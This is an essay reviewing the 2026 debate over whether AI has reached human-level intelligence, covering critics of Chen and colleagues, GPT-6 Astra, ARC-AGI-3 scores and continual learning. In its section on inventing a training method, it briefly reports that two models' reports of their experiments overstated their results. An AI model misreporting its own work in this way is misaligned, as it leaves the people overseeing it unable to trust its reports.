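Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026). They are the four academics whose definition Feser attacked. Two, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, are philosophers, and the others work on machine learning and linguistics. They point out that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and they want us to judge machines the same way. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Someone who sees wet pavements and dripping trees concludes that it has rained because rain best explains both, although neither sign is proof.

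Chen and colleagues' standard requires both breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning real strength in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either, and they don't require a machine to work like a brain. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The middle level is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues thought that models had reached the first two levels.

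Philosophers who discussed the essay in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quoted several of its replies to objections. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no world model by saying that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. They argue that intelligence doesn't require setting one's own goals, and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when people asked. They also argue that it doesn't require a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. In response to the objection that models make things up, they note that people have false memories. Models need far more data than children do, but the essay compares this to chess, where a master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

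The chess answer works if "human level" means a level of performance, but it doesn't answer someone like Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. In the same discussion, Daniel Story noted a different problem with the answer about bodies. The essay first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, then calls it biased to count tasks that involve controlling a body.

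Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected to the whole inference. In principle, a big enough look-up table could hold a ready-made reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. It would have to be very big. If a conversation runs to 500 tokens, and each can be any of the 128,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary, the number of possible conversations is:

$$128{,}000^{500} \approx 10^{2553}$$

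The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to build the table. Maudlin knows that nobody could build it, and says he is making the conceptual point that intelligence can't consist of giving good replies. He is right, but Chen and colleagues are weighing explanations of real machines, and the table can't be how any of those work. A machine that fits in a data centre and replies sensibly to new conversations must be working out its replies somehow.

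Maudlin's other argument is better. We can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but we should look more closely if we know that many people have been making imitation fruit. Engineers built language models to produce text like ours, so fluent conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. The argument gives us much less reason to discount a new proof, because a machine can't produce one just by sounding like a mathematician.

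The best-known reply in *Nature* came from Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of AGI. The people who introduced the term wanted flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas a test measures a particular ability under controlled conditions, and developers can train systems to pass it. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also think that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason about people.

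In one of their examples, models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often agreed with human judges, but they tended to give a confident verdict even when evidence was thin or contradictory, while people were more cautious. An overall agreement rate would hide this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the ratings.

### Which of the critics' premises have held up

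Quattrociocchi and colleagues needed to explain why models had solved some open problems in mathematics, such as some of those left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the models had mostly searched through known techniques and recombined them, and they added that some of the problems had stayed open because hardly anyone had worked on them.

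The autumn's results have made this premise outdated. OpenAI's October proof about Yang–Mills theory settled half of a Millennium Prize problem. The whole problem has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, so obscurity can't explain why that half was still open. Critics can still say that the models recombine known techniques, as human mathematicians also do, but nobody has a test that separates an ingenious recombination from a new idea. Chen and colleagues didn't say that models had reached the highest of their three levels, but it now looks within reach, at least in mathematics.

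Two more premises have become less accurate. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks and depend heavily on people to set up, check and correct their work. Models now often finish a day's programming without help, and Anthropic's model found its algorithm for 3-SAT by itself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says some detailed instructions his staff wrote for earlier models make the newest one perform worse. People still choose most of the problems, though, and decide whether the answers are worth having.

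The economic premise is harder to judge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of companies report worthwhile returns. Most of the forecast period is still to come, and the evidence on returns comes from older models. A slow economic effect is also weak evidence about intelligence if Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions determine how fast AI changes the economy.

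Their doubts about reliability have held up better, since even the best models still miss some of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to the same journal, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. He argues that we have to explain what people do by appealing to their intelligence, because we don't fully know how human minds work. But engineers built language models, and we know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of what the models do. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

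No machine could meet that condition, because every machine's output has a mechanical explanation. People would fail it too once neuroscientists explained how the brain works, and it would be odd to conclude that we were no longer intelligent. Knowing how a model was trained also explains little about how it solves problems. Natural selection built the human brain, but knowing that the brain helped our ancestors survive doesn't explain how Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

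### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the previous model might already have crossed most people's threshold, or Astra or the model after it might do so.

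Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that AGI had arrived. It was his second such announcement of the year, after one prompted by the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, 2026). OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so Huang had an obvious reason to be pleased. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

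The AGI Society, which runs a series of conferences on the subject, found that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's game and Nilsson's employment test to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The society also found that no test is generally accepted.

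Astra's scores were uneven. It got 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer and 57.9 per cent on a set of tasks that involve typing commands. Nobody had tried it on several of the other proposed tests. For Turing's game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A claim that Astra is generally intelligent has to rest on what Astra itself can do. At about the same time, OpenAI produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model found it, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

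Another test is a set of ten very different tasks that Marcus drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the tasks call for something closer to superintelligence. It sets a much lower standard and concludes that AGI is here but "barely competent", partly because Astra can learn during a task but keeps nothing afterwards. Goertzel, who has used the model, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it has no creative spark. A machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do would easily count as AGI by many definitions, so his complaint must be about originality.

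### Learning a game without instructions

The strongest piece of evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games. François Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, designed them to measure how well a system copes with something new. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and some controls but isn't told the rules, and has to work out what the controls do, guess the goal and reach it. The games assume only basic notions, such as objects, of the kind Spelke calls core knowledge. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every one.

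The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't lower the standard. A low score therefore comes mostly from aimless exploring. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models from earlier in 2026 scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent.

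By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, which puzzled its developers because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the program that connected the model to the games. The model reasons privately before each move, but the program discarded this reasoning afterwards. That left the model with a record of its moves and a few brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the program also deleted the oldest part.

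OpenAI's staff changed both settings. They kept the private reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it got too long, a step they call compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The staff estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on games that it keeps out of public view. These are the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

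| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different effort levels. At the same level, keeping Astra's earlier reasoning available raised the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. In the standard set-up, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. These were very good, and used a shorthand it made up for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded the next moves for two coloured mechanisms. But a note holds only what seemed important at the time. With its earlier reasoning available, Astra needed little new reasoning between moves, which is presumably why the effort setting stopped mattering.

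ARC Prize thinks a future AGI ought to manage in the standard set-up, which gives every company's model the same conditions and all the information it needs. For a comparison with people, though, the higher score seems fairer, because Astra got the lower one with its memory wiped after every move, a handicap the human testers didn't have.

With its reasoning kept and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It calls the result a milestone but says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike real life, have fixed rules and goals.

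Another reservation is that the score counts only actions within the game, while Chollet's own definition of intelligence takes account of what a system knew at the start. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text, which must have included a great deal about games. The human testers had also played games before, but they had read far less about them. Even so, the critics had asked for competence in unfamiliar situations, and Astra's performance is a clear case of it.

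### Ten abilities, scored one by one

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted a standard that one spectacular result couldn't satisfy. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they chose ten broad abilities from a theory that psychologists have built from a century of intelligence tests, and made each worth ten points. They left out physical skill. Marcus and Brynjolfsson are among the 33 authors.

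| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These are also the newest scores on the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition, so there is no official score for Astra. It would certainly do better than GPT-5. One of the points GPT-5 missed was for working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is most of what ARC-AGI-3 requires, and vision has improved a lot since. In a note to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, puts the chance of a score of 95 or more at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent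 by the end of 2030. The essay *Continual Learning* argues instead that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while systems lack the ability to go on learning.

The total is a convenience, and a slightly misleading one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but adding up points doesn't work like that. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90. Suppose we instead multiply the ten shares, a₁ to a₁₀, each between 0 and 1, and take the tenth root:

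$$G = (a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_{10})^{1/10}$$

GPT-5 then scores zero because one of its shares is zero. If it earned a single point for storing memories, G would rise to 49 per cent, while the ordinary total would rise only from 57 to 58. Neither formula is the correct one, and Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly advise looking at the whole profile.

The zero for storing memories is the most contentious score in the table. The tests are everyday tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday or the plot of a film it saw last weekend. A model with a file of notes could pass some of them, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such aids "contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. They are referring to putting months of documents into a model's input and letting it search a database for what it can't remember. Brockman considers these aids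 a perfectly good form of memory.

### Does a system have to go on learning?

Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, because their weights are fixed. When circumstances change, human experts have to collect new data and train a new model or train the old one further. The researchers consider this a practical weakness as well as a difference from children, because real life keeps changing and always contains cases that weren't in the training data, however large that data is.

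Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Astra started each game without knowing the rules and finished it playing more efficiently than most people. Its weights did not change, so this was in-context learning, but most people would say that it had learned the game. Dupoux and colleagues can rightly say that the model retains none of this learning. Without a record of its earlier play, Astra would have to learn the same game from scratch.

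A longer input only postpones the problem. An office worker who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would take in 5 million in a working year, or nearly 7 million tokens. Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes per token for its intermediate results, so a year's experience would take up about 2 terabytes, some fifteen times as much as the model's weights. Newer designs need less memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues also expect so much material to overload the model's attention, and doubt that longer inputs can work for tasks that build on weeks of experience.

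Brockman answers that the model can write things down. He told Stratechery that two years earlier people would have insisted on extremely long inputs, but that a shorter input with a file of notes had turned out to go "unreasonably far". He cares whether the system learns from its user and adapts, and considers it a detail whether its memory is stored in the weights or in a file.

That seems right for facts and explicit rules. A model that has noted that a client hates email will phone next time. It is more doubtful for skills that nobody can put into words. A radiologist who has seen ten thousand scans notices things she couldn't have learned from her predecessor's notebook. Models can close part of this gap by saving programs as well as notes. In one set-up, Astra wrote itself small libraries of code for particular games, including one to predict where patrolling guards would go.

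David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, defended the models by comparing them to people with amnesia. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation, so it would be strange to deny that he had general intelligence. But he couldn't live alone or take up a new profession, so he would have done badly on Nilsson's employment test. He could still improve with practice. Over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he never remembered having done it before. A model with a notebook has roughly the opposite problem, because it can store facts but doesn't retain skills from practice.

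The obvious remedy is to let the weights change in use. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The weights in one part of a network form a table, W, with d rows and d columns. Instead of changing all of W, the training procedure leaves it alone and learns two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and d columns:

$$W' = W + BA$$

With d at 8,192 and r at 16, W has about 67 million numbers, while A and B together have about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter therefore takes little storage, which makes it practical to keep a separate one for every customer or job.

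Networks trained on something new tend to lose earlier knowledge, because the same weights serve many purposes. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a model new facts, then tested it on general questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89 per cent when training changed all the weights, and by 71 per cent when training changed only a LoRA adapter. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the few slots that the new facts used much more than other text did. The model learned the facts just as well, and its score fell by only 11 per cent.

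In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model rewrite a passage as study notes, then trained the model on those notes. When tested without the passage, it answered 47 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But it too forgot earlier passages as it learned later ones.

These results make continual learning look like a difficult engineering problem, and give no sign that it is impossible. But they fall far short of a model that gets steadily better at an office job over a year. Javed and Sutton think that will require different algorithms. Companies have another reason to be cautious, because a model that changes with use is no longer the one they tested for safety.

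Whether the gap disqualifies current models depends on what one wanted from human-level AI. Chen and colleagues ask what a system can do now, so the gap doesn't disqualify models by their standard. It clearly does under Turing's original plan, which was for a child machine to keep learning from its teacher, because a machine that stopped learning after each lesson and forgot it would make little progress.

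### Inventing a training method

Research is a good place to look for the effects of this gap, because a researcher has to learn from one failed experiment what to try next. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and that the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments.

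GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method did, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports also overstated their results, the sort of misplaced confidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues complained about. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

Few people could have invented the method either, so the failure doesn't show that the models are below an ordinary adult's level, but it does show that skill at proving theorems doesn't automatically carry over to research in which nobody can check each step. The test is also hard to repeat, because once a method is published, the next models train on it and Epoch AI has to find another that they haven't seen.

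### What would change each side's mind

The disagreement about memory could be tested in a workplace. Several companies, each with its own software, customers and unwritten habits, would take on new employees and AI systems for the same jobs for six months. One system would have fixed weights and no memory between tasks, a second would have fixed weights and a file of notes, and a third would keep notes and update its weights every night. Supervisors would correct the employees and the systems in the same way, and the companies would change some of the rules halfway through. Researchers would count how often each repeated a corrected mistake, and check every month whether each could still do what it did in the first week.

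If the system with notes improved as fast as the people and kept improving, Dupoux and colleagues' claim would still be true of the weights, but it would hardly matter. If the system levelled off after a few weeks while the people kept improving, Brockman's detail would be the main problem. If the system succeeded only with the nightly updates, that would be the best evidence that lasting changes to the weights are necessary.

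The same trial would bear on the exchange in *Nature*. Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for reliable competence in new situations without special preparation, and they would have to soften their position if a system showed this in dozens of jobs, including after the rules changed. Chen and colleagues could dismiss slow learning, since they don't count efficiency, but repeated failures at ordinary office judgement would be harder to dismiss because they say models are already strong at practical reasoning. In research, a model that matched an unseen human method and described its own results accurately would remove the best current example of what models can't do.

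Maudlin would want to know how the system did it, and he might change his mind if researchers traced a model's steps to a proof and found that they resembled a mathematician's reasoning. Vannacci's condition would exclude even this evidence, because the steps would be part of the known mechanism.
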